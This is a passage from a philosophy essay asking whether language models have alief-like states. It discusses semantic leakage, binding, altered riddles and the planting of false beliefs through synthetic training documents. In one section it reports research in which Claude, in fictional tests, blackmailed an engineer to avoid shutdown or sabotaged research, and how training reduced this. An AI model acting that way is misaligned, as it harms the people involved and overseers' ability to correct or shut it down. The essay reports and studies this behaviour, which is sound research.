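$$b = \frac{\text{shift when the concept belongs to the person} - \text{shift when it is only nearby}}{\text{shift when the concept belongs to the person}}$$

*b* is 1 if only the person who shops at the store is affected, and 0 if a passerby is affected just as much. Here it is 1 − 0.73 = 0.27, so about a quarter of the effect depends on which person shops at the store. Even that quarter may include some sensible inference, because shopping at a cosmetics store is weak evidence that someone is a woman.

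*Am I Blue or Is My Hobby Counting Teardrops?* (2025) describes another kind of leakage, *expression leakage*, in which emotional but irrelevant words in the prompt change the emotional tone of a model's writing. This is even more like the warm cup, since the effect spreads to whatever the model writes next.

Most of the models in Chen and colleagues' study were small, but larger ones leak too. Holtzman and West (2026), in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, gave models a secret word, told them not to mention it or hint at it, and had them write a short story. The same model then saw two stories and had to pick the one written with a particular secret word. Llama 4 was right 79% of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 was right 78% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The secret word never appeared in the stories, but when it was "lighthouse", Claude wrote about an old man climbing a spiral staircase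 to polish a great lens. GPT-5.4's stories revealed much less. GPT-5.4 itself picked the right one only 42% of the time, and DeepSeek V3.2 did no better than chance.

The secret words had no such effect on short jokes. For 11 of the 15, Claude Opus 4.6 told the same joke about atoms making up everything. The associations seem to matter most when the model has many similarly good ways to continue.

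When Holtzman and West told the models to avoid anything associated with the secret, most overcorrected. With "patience" as the secret, Claude wrote about a man hurling a plate at a wall and speeding off in his car. Its guessing accuracy fell to 25%, well below chance, because its stories looked less like the secret than unrelated stories did. An association alone would have pulled the stories toward patience, so the model must have combined the word with the instruction. A concept can therefore leak into a story while also being part of a structured instruction.

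Leakage fits the description of associative content well, but it is harder to show that it is belief-discordant. "He works as a school bus driver" doesn't contradict anything in the prompt, and the model had to name some job. The secret stories come closer to discordance. Claude Opus 4.6 could name the exact secret word from 14 of 30 of its own stories, so it could often recognize the hints it had been told not to give. But an instruction isn't a claim that the model accepts, so failing to follow it is different from contradicting a belief.

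### How models bind properties to objects

Leakage doesn't mean that models can't bind. They can usually answer questions about several people without mixing them up, and Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, worked out one way they do this. In their main example, the prompt places Alice in France's capital and Bob in Thailand's, and the model has to name Bob's city. They found evidence for the following steps:

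1. The model gives each pair an internal tag, which the researchers call a *binding ID*. Alice and France get one tag, and Bob and Thailand get another.
2. It adds the tag to its representation of each person.
3. It adds a matching tag to its representation of that person's country.
4. When a question mentions Bob, it looks for the country whose tag matches Bob's, finds Thailand and answers "Bangkok".

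The tags are vectors, so adding one is ordinary addition. If $f(a)$ represents a country $a$ and $b(k)$ is the tag for pair number $k$, the model's activation at that country is approximately

$$\Gamma(a, k) = f(a) + b(k)$$

This predicts that we can change who lives where by swapping the tags and leaving the words alone. Feng and Steinhardt estimated the difference between the two tags by averaging over many prompts, then added it to one activation and subtracted it from the other. This is how often LLaMA 30B still answered correctly:

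| Tags swapped | Question about the first person | Question about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| Only the countries' tags | 0% | 3% |
| Only the people's tags | 0% | 1% |
| Both | 97% | 99% |

Swapping one set of tags almost always broke the right pairing, and swapping both restored it. Random vectors had hardly any effect. The same mechanism appeared in every sufficiently large model of the two families studied, although the models answered one type of question differently.

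These tags matter to Mandelbaum's argument because they mark which ideas belong together, rather than adding another idea to the list, as a picture of the bottle would. If we call this a very simple kind of structure, Mandelbaum is right that binding requires structure. But two representations with matching tags are much simpler than a sentence in the head, so binding alone may not require a full proposition. Using the pairing as a premise would be stronger evidence of propositional content, and the model does something like this when it gets from "Thailand" to "Bangkok".

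Binding becomes less reliable with longer lists. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) studied nine models with prompts such as "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie. Who loves pie?" and found three ways of retrieving the answer. A *positional* mechanism looks up the clause by its place in the list, here the second. A *lexical* mechanism uses the word "pie" to find the name paired with it. A *reflexive* mechanism follows a pointer straight to the word "Ann".

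With 20 groups in the list, the positional mechanism worked well at the beginning and end but became imprecise in the middle, where it accounted for only about 20% of one model's behavior. When the researchers made this mechanism point to a particular position, the model often answered from a neighboring group. This kind of error attaches the wrong property to a particular person, whereas leakage affects anyone mentioned.

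Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026), in *Legible Failures*, looked more closely at such errors. Their prompts assigned a different task to each of eight entities, added 64 random tokens, and then asked for one entity's task. They also trained a probe to read the right task from the model's activations. When a model answered incorrectly, the probe still found the right task about 32% of the time on average, compared with 12.5% by chance. When the question was about a different entity, the probe's output tended to change to that entity's task, so it wasn't just detecting which tasks were in the prompt.

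The researchers then steered eight models toward the task the probe had found. This raised the models' accuracy by an average of 17 percentage points, although it also changed some right answers to wrong ones. So the models sometimes had the right pairing in a usable form but gave a different answer.

That only weakly resembles believing one thing and alieving another. The tasks were random, so no familiar association favored the wrong one. The model was also asked directly, so its wrong answer was the one it endorsed. These errors are failures to retrieve information, and stronger models make few of them. Qwen2.5-14B answered correctly about 98% of the time.

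Models may also bind information in a form that some monitoring tools miss. In *A Bag of Concepts?*, Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026) could read who did what to whom almost perfectly from the full activations of three models, but not from the small part of those activations that researchers can translate into words. Finding only a loose set of active concepts is therefore weak evidence that a model's state is merely associative.

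### Two jars of sugar

We could test whether an alief-like response is bound to a particular object by asking a cooking assistant to decide whether to use each of two jars. The prompt would state that both contain sugar and that one was labeled "cyanide" as a harmless exercise. If the label makes the assistant avoid only the labeled jar, the response is bound to that jar. If it also makes the assistant warier of the other jar, the flour and the oven, the response is more like the one in the warm cup example.

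Suppose the assistant refuses 10% of jars when there is no cyanide label in the kitchen. With the label, it refuses the labeled jar 40% of the time and the other jar 15% of the time. The increases are 30 and 5 percentage points, so *b* is (30 − 5)/30, or about 0.83. Most of the effect is specific to the labeled jar, whereas most of the gender effect that Chen and colleagues measured was not specific in this way.

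A tester could also swap the tags. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) describes a way to do this at the point where a question mentions an object, by averaging tags over one set of names and testing the averages on other names. If the swap made the assistant avoid the other jar instead, its caution would depend on the same kind of binding as its answers about Alice and Bob. The test would also require the assistant to affirm that both jars contain sugar, since otherwise it might just believe that one is poisonous.

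### Does the model reason from its wrong answer?

"The surgeon is the boy's mother" can be true or false, but the state behind it may still lack propositional content. People also blurt out sentences by association, as when someone answers "How are you?" with "Fine, thanks" without having considered the matter. Whether the model's state has propositional content depends on whether the model can use the answer as a premise.

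We can find out by asking about something that follows from the answer. The altered surgeon riddle, in which the surgeon is explicitly the boy's father, allows several such questions:

| Follow-up question | If the familiar story acts as a premise | If the model drops it |
|---|---|---|
| How would a nurse refer to the surgeon? | "She" | "He" |
| The surgeon's spouse arrives. What should the receptionist say? | "Your wife is upstairs." | "Your husband is upstairs." |
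| Was anyone else hurt? | "Yes, the boy's father died in the crash." | "The prompt doesn't mention anyone else." |

The result is hard to interpret because the model's first answer is still in the context. The model may write "she" only to stay consistent with that answer, as someone finishing another author's story would. A tester could compare this with a version in which the same answer comes from an imaginary student. A better test would be to ask about the receptionist straight after the riddle, before the model has answered it. If the model then wrote "your wife", that would suggest the familiar story had affected its reasoning without being written down. That phrase is also less likely than "mother" to come from memorized discussions of the riddle.

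The Claude Sonnet 4 transcript that simonw posted contains what looks like an inference. The model apparently arrived at two fathers by combining the father in the prompt with the one who dies in the original riddle. The bandana case has the same form, where a premise that nobody would openly defend combines with ordinary knowledge to produce a new conclusion.

But "two fathers" is also a common answer to the original riddle, so the model may have recalled the whole answer. Its quick retraction doesn't show that the idea was never a premise, since people can also stop believing something once a question exposes the mistake.

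Another example is a viral puzzle about a cup with a sealed top and an open bottom. The cup is upside down, but IBM reports that ChatGPT declared it impossible to drink from and concluded that it was a "gag gift or novelty cup". That would be a reasonable explanation if nobody could drink from the cup, so the model seems to have drawn a further conclusion from its mistake. This is only one anecdote, and we don't know how the model would have answered a direct question about turning the cup over.

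In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) collected questions to which ChatGPT and GPT-4 often gave a wrong answer and then defended it with a false claim. When the researchers checked those claims in a separate context, ChatGPT recognized 67% of its own mistakes and GPT-4 recognized 87%. To defend an answer, a model has to produce claims that would support it if they were true, and word association alone doesn't guarantee that.

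Errors in longer conversations are harder to interpret. In *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), a benchmark based on real patients' questions, GPT-5 was wrong 38.6% of the time right after a wrong answer, but only 6.3% of the time after a correct one. GPT-5 may have been building on its mistakes. But some conversations are about harder topics, so errors would cluster even if the model never used one answer to produce the next.

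Models also often abandon a wrong answer when users question it. One of the models in *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?* (2026) corrected 62% to 70% of its wrong answers to answerable questions. This doesn't show whether it would have reasoned from those answers if nobody had objected. A neutral follow-up, like the one about the receptionist, is a better test because it doesn't hint that the answer was wrong.

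Hase and colleagues used a similar idea to look for beliefs in models. They checked, for example, whether a model that accepted that vipers are vertebrates also accepted that vipers have brains. The results were mixed. They also edited the models' weights to change one answer at a time, and many of the other answers that changed had no sensible connection to it. This could mean that the answers were linked more by association than by logic, but the unrelated changes may also have been side effects of the editing. The models were also so small that the results are weak evidence of how current ones reason.

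### Two sides of the dilemma

This evidence supports dividing the cases, though not cleanly. Semantic leakage is associative. Chen and colleagues showed that it mostly doesn't depend on binding, and the idioms show that it doesn't even need the relevant meaning of a word. Mandelbaum's objection that associations can't explain behavior doesn't apply to leakage, since the behavior isn't directed at a particular object. But this doesn't help the case for alief much, because we can explain leakage as something like priming, without positing another kind of state.

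The stock answers to altered riddles probably have propositional content. They attach a property to a particular person, and models sometimes appear to reason from the same false assumptions. The evidence for this is much weaker than the evidence about leakage. Feng and Steinhardt showed that models can bind attributes to entities, but not that the stock answers rely on the mechanism they found. The errors that Ravulapalli and colleagues studied are specific to one object but don't conflict with the model's beliefs. The best examples of reasoning from a stock answer are single transcripts that could be explained in other ways.

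Some errors also involve both association and propositional content. *On the Brittleness of LLMs* (2025) tested whether models could tell if a word was in a given set. Most models were more likely to wrongly include a word if it was related in meaning to the words in the set. For example, if the set is "apple, pear, plum", a model would be more likely to include "cherry" than "hammer". The association makes the mistake more likely, but the result is a definite claim that "cherry" is in the set. The same may be true of the surgeon riddle, where familiar wording prompts a claim about who the surgeon is.

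How a response arises and what kind of content it has are therefore separate questions. Gendler could accept that the stock answers are propositional, but she would then have to explain how they differ from beliefs. For Mandelbaum, it isn't enough that they conflict with what the model endorses, because he would see two contradictory beliefs. He suggests looking for a difference in how the states respond to evidence.

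## Do the responses resist evidence and change only with retraining?

Gendler separates alief from belief mainly because they change in different ways. Beliefs should track the truth, so they change in response to evidence, whereas aliefs change with habit. The woman on the Skywalk could read an engineer's report on the glass and believe all of it without feeling any steadier, but after a month of working there as a guide, she might barely notice the drop.

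If a model's responses divided in the same way, that would help answer Mandelbaum's question of how an alief with propositional content would differ from a belief. But philosophers dispute whether even people's responses divide this way.

### Evidence and habit in people

In *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, Schwitzgebel argues that Gendler overstates the contrast. When he starts parking in a new lot, he starts walking in a new direction as he leaves the office, sometimes immediately and without further thought. Someone who learns that "LOL" stands for "laughing out loud", not "lots of love", will start to react differently to messages that contain it. Both responses are automatic, but new information changes them.

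Schwitzgebel's own example of Ben, a forgetful driver, shows why the contrast is still tempting. Ben reads in an email that the bridge he takes to work is closed and realizes that he needs another route, but he still drives toward the bridge on each of the next two days. The walk to the parking lot and the drive to the bridge are similar habits, but only the walk adjusts quickly to what the person knows, which suggests a difference of degree.

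Judgments that people sincerely avow can also resist evidence. Another of Schwitzgebel's characters, Juliet, is a white philosophy professor who argues that all races are equally intelligent but is more surprised when a black student makes a clever comment than when a white student does. On Gendler's account, Juliet's judgment responds to evidence but her surprise doesn't. Schwitzgebel suspects that her politics strongly influence the judgment, and that she would be slow to change it if the evidence changed. He also expects that her spontaneous reactions would eventually improve if she met enough brilliant black students.

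In *Against Alief*, Mandelbaum also cites well-known findings that beliefs can resist evidence. People sometimes become more confident in a view after reading ambiguous evidence against it, and some doomsday cults have become more convinced after the predicted day passed. But he allows that people probably revise less central beliefs when they get new evidence.

He therefore suggests that alief would be a useful category if we found a state with propositional content that persisted despite evidence that changed the person's beliefs. The content has to be propositional because a mere association doesn't represent anything as true, so evidence can't count against it.

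Mandelbaum suggests that such a state might change only through something like *extinction*, in which a learned response fades because the cue keeps occurring without its usual result. For example, a dog that has learned to expect food when a bell rings will stop drooling if the bell keeps ringing without food. But each ring without food is also evidence that the bell no longer signals food, so extinction doesn't completely separate habit from evidence.

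### Where a model gets its evidence and habits

In a language model, evidence most naturally corresponds to information in the context, while something like habit comes from changes to the weights. For example, a user who says that the surgeon is the boy's father gives the model evidence that lasts for one chat, while a developer who trains it on thousands of altered riddles changes its habits.

Pretraining doesn't fit this division because it exposes the model to evidence and drills it at the same time. Suppose the training data contains 5,000 web pages with the surgeon riddle and its usual answer, "his mother". Training on those pages gives the model 5,000 pieces of testimony that this answer is correct and 5,000 rounds of practice in producing it, both through the same adjustments to its weights.

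Fascendini and colleagues found a link between remembering a riddle and getting its altered version wrong, which could reflect either a habit or a belief. The mistake looks like a habit because the practiced answer turns up where it no longer fits, but a person who had come to believe that "his mother" is the answer to this riddle might also make it.

Slocum and colleagues cite research on what models learn when documents in their training data disagree. The models tended to adopt the claim that occurred more often, which could be explained by sensitivity to evidence or by drill through repetition. They also favored sources that looked trustworthy, which is harder to explain by drill alone.

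If a response changes permanently only with retraining, that doesn't show it is an alief. A released model's weights normally stay fixed, so no prompt can permanently remove its tendency to answer "his mother" or its tendency to name Paris as the capital of France. A better test is whether evidence in the context changes what the model affirms without changing how it responds.

### Warnings and corrections

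General warnings help a little with altered puzzles. In *Phantom Recall*, Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025) made 149 variations of 25 classic puzzles and tested five small open models with and without extra instructions. These included warnings not to use outside knowledge or make assumptions about missing information, but they didn't identify what had changed in the puzzle. Accuracy rose by between 4.7 and 10.1 percentage points with the instructions, but the best model still got only 56.4% of the puzzles right.

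Li and colleagues found that warnings can also make models cautious when they don't need to be. They gave four models three kinds of advice on their everyday scenarios, such as listing the conditions that a goal requires, and measured whether each model got better at choosing the cautious option only when it was necessary. Only one of the 12 combinations of advice and model produced a statistically reliable improvement, and it was small. Telling GPT-5.4 to list the conditions hardly changed its answers when a requirement applied, but made it choose the cautious option about 5 percentage points more often when no requirement did.

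A fourth instruction told the models to imagine that the most important object or place in the scenario was unavailable. DeepSeek R1 then often answered as if the requirement always applied, and its score for telling the two situations apart fell from 0.84 to about 0.53. By contrast, stating the relevant requirement helped the models that most often missed it. Those models responded to a specific fact, as Gendler expects beliefs to.

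A model can also notice that something is wrong and fail to act on it. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem*, gave 14 models 30 pairs of mechanics problems. In each pair, one problem was valid and the other was impossible because of a single changed value or assumption. For example, the forces on a beam might imply that its left end lifts off the ground, while a gauge reading in the problem shows that end moving down. The models had to label each problem "solved" or "cannot solve".

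In the first round, three recent Claude models failed to reject 12 of their 90 impossible problems. The models pointed out the flaw in all 12 replies, but in 11 they solved a corrected problem and still labeled the original "solved". That label looks like a belief-discordant response, since it conflicts with what the model has just written.

Yang and Wang then replaced the "cannot solve" label with "flawed" and asked for the type of defect and a reason. Claude Opus 5 rejected all 30 impossible problems with this form, compared with 12 in a new run with the old one. The 12 may be unusually low, because the model had rejected between 23 and 29 in earlier runs. Claude Opus 4.8 rejected 30 instead of 9, but it solved fewer of the valid problems (19 instead of 24).

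The new form provided no evidence about the beam, so these responses were not simply resisting evidence. "Flawed" is a much better label than "cannot solve" for a problem that the model has just repaired and solved. The form may also have prompted some models to look for defects. Either way, the error is unlike a visitor's fear on the Skywalk, which a better word for the glass wouldn't remove.

Corrections are harder to interpret because the model's earlier answer is usually still in the context. *Position Matters More Than Channel* (2026) examined this by giving a model bad advice about questions it had answered correctly. The advice made 28% to 40% of its right answers wrong when its earlier answer wasn't in the context. Including the earlier answer and reasoning reduced this effect by 22 percentage points when the advice was a bare note, and by 16 when it came with a rationale. The reduction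 didn't depend on whether the earlier answer was attributed to the model or to someone else.

An earlier wrong answer in the context also made a short correction work less often, by about 40 percentage points after allowing for answers that would have changed anyway. A model may therefore keep answering "his mother" partly because it has already written those words. To find out whether the stock answer itself resists evidence, a tester should put the correction in a copy of the context that leaves out the first answer.

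### When the context contradicts a learned fact

*Memory vs. Context?* (2026) uses the term *context-memory conflict* for cases where the context contradicts something the model learned in training, such as a passage that says London is the capital of France. The altered surgeon riddle is arguably such a conflict, because the prompt describes a father where the familiar version has a mother.

Early research suggested that models often stick to what they learned. *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (2026) cites a 2021 study by Longpre and colleagues in which models failed to override memorized facts. Later models change their answers much more readily. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026), four of five models followed a single contradictory source at least 94% of the time, even when their confidence in the original fact was high. Models were more likely to ignore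 a passage in which one name had been crudely swapped for another than a fluent passage that made the same false claim.

This seems to support a division like Gendler's. A new passage can easily change a model's answer about a fact, but models often give the familiar answer to the surgeon riddle even when the prompt plainly contradicts it. However, the two tasks are quite different, because the model can answer the factual question by copying the relevant words from the passage, while in the riddle it has to recognize that a detail removes the need for a clever solution.

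A changed answer also doesn't prove that the model responded to evidence. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* describes an earlier study in which, in over 60% of cases, models stopped giving an answer they had learned when other text came first, whether or not that text was relevant. In principle, a passage about medieval poetry could disrupt an answer about who directed *The Dark Knight*. A good experiment therefore needs an irrelevant control passage of similar length.

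Models can also use claims from a passage without treating them as true. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) put false facts in a marked part of the prompt and asked the small model Qwen3-8B questions that depended on them. When the untrained model used a fact, it nearly always mentioned that the fact came from the prompt. A person can likewise write "according to your notes, the bridge is open" without believing that it is.

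We could apply Mandelbaum's test more directly by adding evidence gradually. The prompt would first tell the surgeon story without stating the surgeon's sex. We would then add a colleague's remark about "him", a hospital record that lists the surgeon as a man, and finally a birth certificate that names the surgeon as the boy's father. After each clue, we would ask about the surgeon's sex in one copy of the context and pose the riddle in another.

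Hypothetically, the model might affirm that the surgeon is a man 20% of the time at first, then 70%, 90% and 99% as the clues accumulate. If it still answered "his mother" to 80% of the riddles at every stage, that stock answer would be resisting evidence that had changed what the model affirmed. If the stock answer became steadily rarer, it would be changing as a belief should.

The test doesn't require the model to weigh the clues perfectly, because an imperfect update is still a response to evidence. In *LLMs Are Not (Consistently) Bayesian*, Chen, Jörke and colleagues compared how models update their probabilities with what Bayes' rule requires. Some ways of presenting evidence led to nearly ideal updates, while others led models to use a rule of thumb that often worked better in practice.

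### Putting new facts into the weights

Researchers can also change what a model has learned and then see how well the new fact withstands criticism. Slocum and colleagues did this with 24 false claims, including that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F, when the normal temperature is about 350°F. They compared three methods:

- *Prompting*: they wrote 20 persuasive prompts for each claim and used the most effective one.
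- *Fact editing*: they altered the weights directly to replace one association with another, such as 350°F with 450°F.
- *Training on synthetic documents*: they trained the model on invented documents that treated the claim as true, as in their experiments with warnings.

The first test was whether the model used the claim in tasks that didn't mention it. For the cake claim, the model had to write code for a smart oven, answer questions about safety in bakery kitchens and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. Prompting and synthetic documents both worked well for most claims. Fact editing worked poorly, often changing one consequence of a claim without producing a coherent view.

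The researchers then told the models that their training had included something false and asked them to rely on common sense and first principles. They also had another model argue against the claim over four turns. The prompted models often abandoned the claim, while the models trained on documents usually kept it and sometimes tried to convince their opponent. Having the models write up to about 1,200 tokens of reasoning made little difference.

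These implanted claims come close to what Mandelbaum was looking for. They have propositional content, since the model can use the baking temperature as a premise when it estimates a budget. They also resist counterarguments, and it took a large amount of repetition to produce them. But Mandelbaum's test requires evidence to change what someone believes while another state persists. The model affirms the implanted claims when asked, so they are more like stubborn beliefs than aliefs.

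Slocum and colleagues found that the variety of the documents was an important reason why the claims affected so many tasks, and that training on paraphrases of the same description was less effective. If the model were only learning to repeat a phrase, we would expect paraphrases to have worked better, so repetition isn't the whole explanation either.

In the most alief-like result, a model resembled someone who applies a rule out of habit while knowing it is false. The model was trained on documents in which gravity follows an inverse cube law, which is obviously false, and it then used this law to solve physics problems. But when the researchers gave it a text that asserted the law and asked what was wrong with the text, it could identify the law as false.

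However, the instruction to find a mistake is a strong hint, and the model gave its two answers in different contexts. Slocum and colleagues tested the model's beliefs with an open question about the topic, and by that measure it had accepted the false law. It is therefore unclear which answer the model endorses. The entry test, with a neutral question about the law, could settle this.

Sutradhar and Roger trained a model in a way that makes evidence and habit even harder to tell apart. Their training documents covered up to about 10,000 false facts, and a note in the prompt before each document stated the relevant fact. They wanted the model to learn to treat any fact in that position as something it already knew. They then tested it with facts it had not seen in training.

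An answer counted as a success only if the model acted on the fact without mentioning the prompt as its source. On simple questions, the original model succeeded 9% of the time. The rate rose to 65% after training on 100 facts and to 86% after training on 10,000. The new facts came from the context, but the training had changed how readily the model acted on them. How much a model relies on evidence in its context can therefore also be a habit.

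The resulting belief was still weaker than one produced by training on documents about a single fact. The model was more likely to give it up when a user expressed doubt and mentioned authoritative sources. The model reached 86% on facts written by the same generator as its training facts, but did worse on false facts from public datasets.

### When a new fact spreads

A belief normally comes up only when it is relevant. Someone who learns a new baking temperature will use it in recipes, but won't mention it when a friend asks about train times. Slocum and colleagues found that a model trained only on documents about a false claim mentioned the claim too readily in reply to unrelated questions. Mixing ordinary web pages into the training data helped prevent this, as did putting a special marker at the start of each synthetic document.

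Sutradhar and Roger tested for a subtler kind of spread, in which learning one false fact makes a model worse at distinguishing what is real. They asked models whether various things were real or fictional and calculated

$$\text{separation} = \text{average } P(\text{real}) \text{ for real things} - \text{average } P(\text{real}) \text{ for fictional things}$$

A model scores 1 if it distinguishes real things from fictional ones perfectly and 0 if it can't distinguish them at all. The fictional things included famous ones, such as Hogwarts, and newly invented ones, such as the "Ondari River". Models trained on documents about a single false fact lost much of this ability, while the model trained on thousands of facts, each stated in the prompt, kept most of it. Both kinds of model did about as well as the original on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so those tests didn't reveal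 the loss.

This spread is hard to explain as a response to evidence, because a document about Roman concrete gives a model no reason to think that an invented river exists. The spread fits a learned association better, perhaps because the training rewards the model for treating unfamiliar claims as real. But Gendler's aliefs don't typically spread indiscriminately either, since an alief needs a suitable cue. The visitor's fear, for example, depends on the drop beneath the glass and ends when she leaves.

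### Drill and reasons

If aliefs change only through habit, practice should help with them more than argument does. The closest comparison in models comes from *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), in which Anthropic researchers tried to stop Claude from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas. Their tests gave the model opportunities to blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down, to sabotage research, and to frame someone for a crime.

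Researchers first used something like drill, training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in dilemmas similar to those in the test. The average rate of misbehavior fell only from 22% to 15%. When the replies in the training examples also explained the ethical reasons for the decision, the rate fell to about 3%. Nearly three times as much of this training reduced it to about 1%.

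The researchers then used conversations in which a user faced a dilemma and Claude gave thoughtful advice. These conversations were quite unlike the test, where Claude itself had to act. Yet 3 million tokens of advice worked as well as 85 million tokens of examples that resembled the test:

| Training for Claude Sonnet 4 | Approximate amount | Misbehavior on the tests |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | None | 22% |
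| Good behavior in similar dilemmas | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same kind of dilemmas, with reasons | 30 million tokens | 3% |
| The same kind of dilemmas, with reasons | 85 million tokens | 1% |
| Advice to users about their own dilemmas | 3 million tokens | 1% |

The advice also carried over better to a separate automated audit of misbehavior in a wider range of situations. Training on dilemmas like the test improved the test results without reducing misbehavior on audits of this kind. Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose training had included such dilemmas, almost never resorted to blackmail in the test, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training.

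In another experiment, the researchers trained a model on stories about AIs behaving well and documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's description of the character and values Claude should have. This reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail.

The narrow effect of training on similar dilemmas resembles habituation, since a visitor who gets used to one glass walkway may still panic on a ladder. The broader effect of training on the advice looks more like persuasion, because someone who accepts a principle can apply it to new cases. The quality of the reasons also mattered. Before training the model on the advice, the researchers had Claude rewrite each reply to fit the constitution better. Without this step, the model misbehaved 19% of the time instead of about 1%.

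But calling this persuasion may go too far. In every case, the same algorithm adjusted the weights by making the model more likely to produce the example text. Even the small set of advice contained 3 million tokens, or roughly two million words, whereas a person can change their mind after hearing an argument once. The researchers also reduced misbehavior by adding descriptions of unneeded tools to their existing safety training and varying the instructions. These changes gave the model no new moral arguments, so variety can broaden the effect of training without persuasion.

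To help separate these explanations, researchers could train one copy of a model on advice with good reasons and a control copy on the same advice with irrelevant reasons of similar length and variety. If both copies improved equally on new dilemmas, the quality of the reasons couldn't explain the improvement. If only the first copy improved, its training would have more in common with persuasion.

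The experiments also didn't show that blackmail conflicted with anything the model endorsed, so they are better evidence of how training changes behavior than of alief. Altered riddles would be a more direct test. One copy of a model could practice answering many altered versions of the surgeon riddle correctly, while another read explanations of why a changed detail can make a familiar solution wrong. The tester would then give both copies the altered chameleon puzzle. If the practice fixed only the surgeon errors and the explanations made no difference, the stock answers would be acting like habits. If the explanations also fixed the chameleon errors, the stock answers would be responding to reasons, which Gendler's aliefs shouldn't do.

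## Would in-between belief describe these cases better?

In Schwitzgebel's full description, Juliet, the professor who argues for racial equality, is surprised when a black student is clever, and her bias also affects her grading and the way she leads discussions. When she helps hire an office manager, she needs more evidence to be convinced that a black applicant is intelligent than that a white one is. She also expects less wit from a black cashier. She may know all this about herself and sometimes try to correct it, but nobody can stay vigilant all the time.

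On Gendler's account, Juliet believes in equality and has racist aliefs. Schwitzgebel describes her without adding a new kind of mental state. He thinks it isn't quite right to say either that she believes the races are intellectually equal or that she doesn't, because she is *in between*. If this description also works for language models, some responses that look like aliefs may only show that a model has part of what it takes to believe the claim it affirms.

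### Belief as a cluster of dispositions

Schwitzgebel borrows the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's example of a skater who believes the ice is dangerously thin. The skater will say so and object if someone calls the ice safe, but will also skate warily, shudder, imagine accidents and warn other people. On Schwitzgebel's view, to believe something is to have a cluster of dispositions like this. His earlier paper *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief* calls the cluster we associate with a belief its *dispositional stereotype*. Nobody could list the whole cluster, just as nobody could list everything a smart person is disposed to do.

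A missing disposition doesn't always count against belief. The skater may fail to warn the others because of blinding sun or a wish to see them fall in. Schwitzgebel calls these excusing conditions, and he thinks they must have limits, since with enough excuses we could credit anyone with any belief. Some people will therefore have many of the dispositions in a cluster and lack the rest without an excuse.

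He compares such people to his computer, which is almost always stable but tends to crash after a print job. "Yes, it's stable" is a good enough answer if his son wants to play games on a plane, but "no" is better if a friend wants to print a dissertation. The most careful answer would be to explain when the computer crashes. Similarly, someone told that "Juliet believes in equality" can correctly predict which side she will take in a debate, but it would be poor advice for a black student deciding whether to take her class.

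Ben, who keeps driving toward the closed bridge, is also an in-between case. He forgets to allow extra time for the journey, and he persuades his spouse to collect the dry cleaning although his new route goes right past the shop. Yet his spouse could reasonably say, "You know the bridge is closed," and Schwitzgebel agrees that he does. Schwitzgebel treats knowledge as a capacity and belief as a tendency, so Ben can have the capacity to use the fact without regularly using it. A language model that states a fact when asked, but often fails to use it in other tasks, could likewise have the capacity without the tendency.

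### Four rival descriptions

Schwitzgebel contrasts his view with four others. The *pro-judgment* view, which he attributes to Gendler and Aaron Zimmerman, is that Juliet definitely believes what she sincerely judges to be true. Zimmerman points out that it would be odd to call an absent-minded person ignorant or to try to persuade them with arguments. Schwitzgebel replies that other criticisms do fit, such as saying that Ben stupidly thought the bridge was open, or that Juliet doesn't believe in equality "deep down".

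His objection about evidence targets this view, and he also thinks the view separates automatic responses from thoughtful judgment when the two are thoroughly mixed. A logic teacher spots a fallacy in a student's homework almost instantly, through something like pattern recognition, and this quick response is intelligent. Conversely, Juliet's racism includes explicit judgments, such as her view that a particular applicant isn't very capable.

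On David Hunter's *anti-judgment* view, Juliet believes black people are less intelligent but is alienated from this belief, as a smoker can be alienated from the desire for a cigarette. If Schwitzgebel had to choose between the two simple answers, he would lean toward this one, because it better predicts how Juliet treats people. But the view leaves out her best assessment of the evidence and how she reasons when she stops to think.

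Darrell Rowbottom defends a *shifting* view of some such cases, on which a person's confidence changes with the situation. Juliet would then believe in equality during a debate and doubt it in front of a new class. Schwitzgebel asks what she believes while she is mowing the lawn and not thinking about race. She can also have both responses at once, as when she agrees with a black student's essay on equality while underrating it.

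Language models' answers depend heavily on context, so the shifting view may seem natural for them. But a company that wants a model to screen job applicants needs to know the model's general tendencies before any chat begins. The view also can't explain a conflict within a single context, which the entry test for belief-discordant responses is meant to detect.

The fourth rival is the *contradictory belief* view, which Schwitzgebel attributes to Brie Gertler and which holds that Juliet believes both that the races are equal and that they aren't. Mandelbaum's explanation of the cyanide study also relies on contradictory beliefs. Schwitzgebel finds the view confusing unless we add how Juliet acts like an egalitarian and how she doesn't, and he thinks that description is the real answer. He also denies that anyone can fully have both beliefs, because they consist of conflicting dispositions.

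Someone who thinks beliefs are stored representations could reply that a mind can store two that contradict each other. Schwitzgebel accepts that this may happen, but he points out that the main theories of this kind also require a belief to be broadly integrated with the rest of the mind. If two contradictory representations are each only partly integrated, the person is again in between believing and not believing.

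Schwitzgebel adds a practical argument, directed mainly against the pro-judgment view. Philosophers treat belief as central to how people understand the world and act in it. If belief is whatever people sincerely avow, they can take "a noxiously comfortable view" of themselves, because they will seem to have the right beliefs as soon as they make the right judgments. Schwitzgebel himself says family matters more to him than work, but he leaves home early, returns late and thinks about philosophy on family vacations. When he asks whether he really has the attitude he should care about most, his best answer is "kind of".

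This argument is about which use of the word "belief" is most useful to us, so it won't persuade someone who thinks there is a deeper fact about what Juliet believes. It still applies fairly directly to language models, since crediting a model with the egalitarian views it states may flatter the company that trained it, though not the model itself.

### The man on the glass floor

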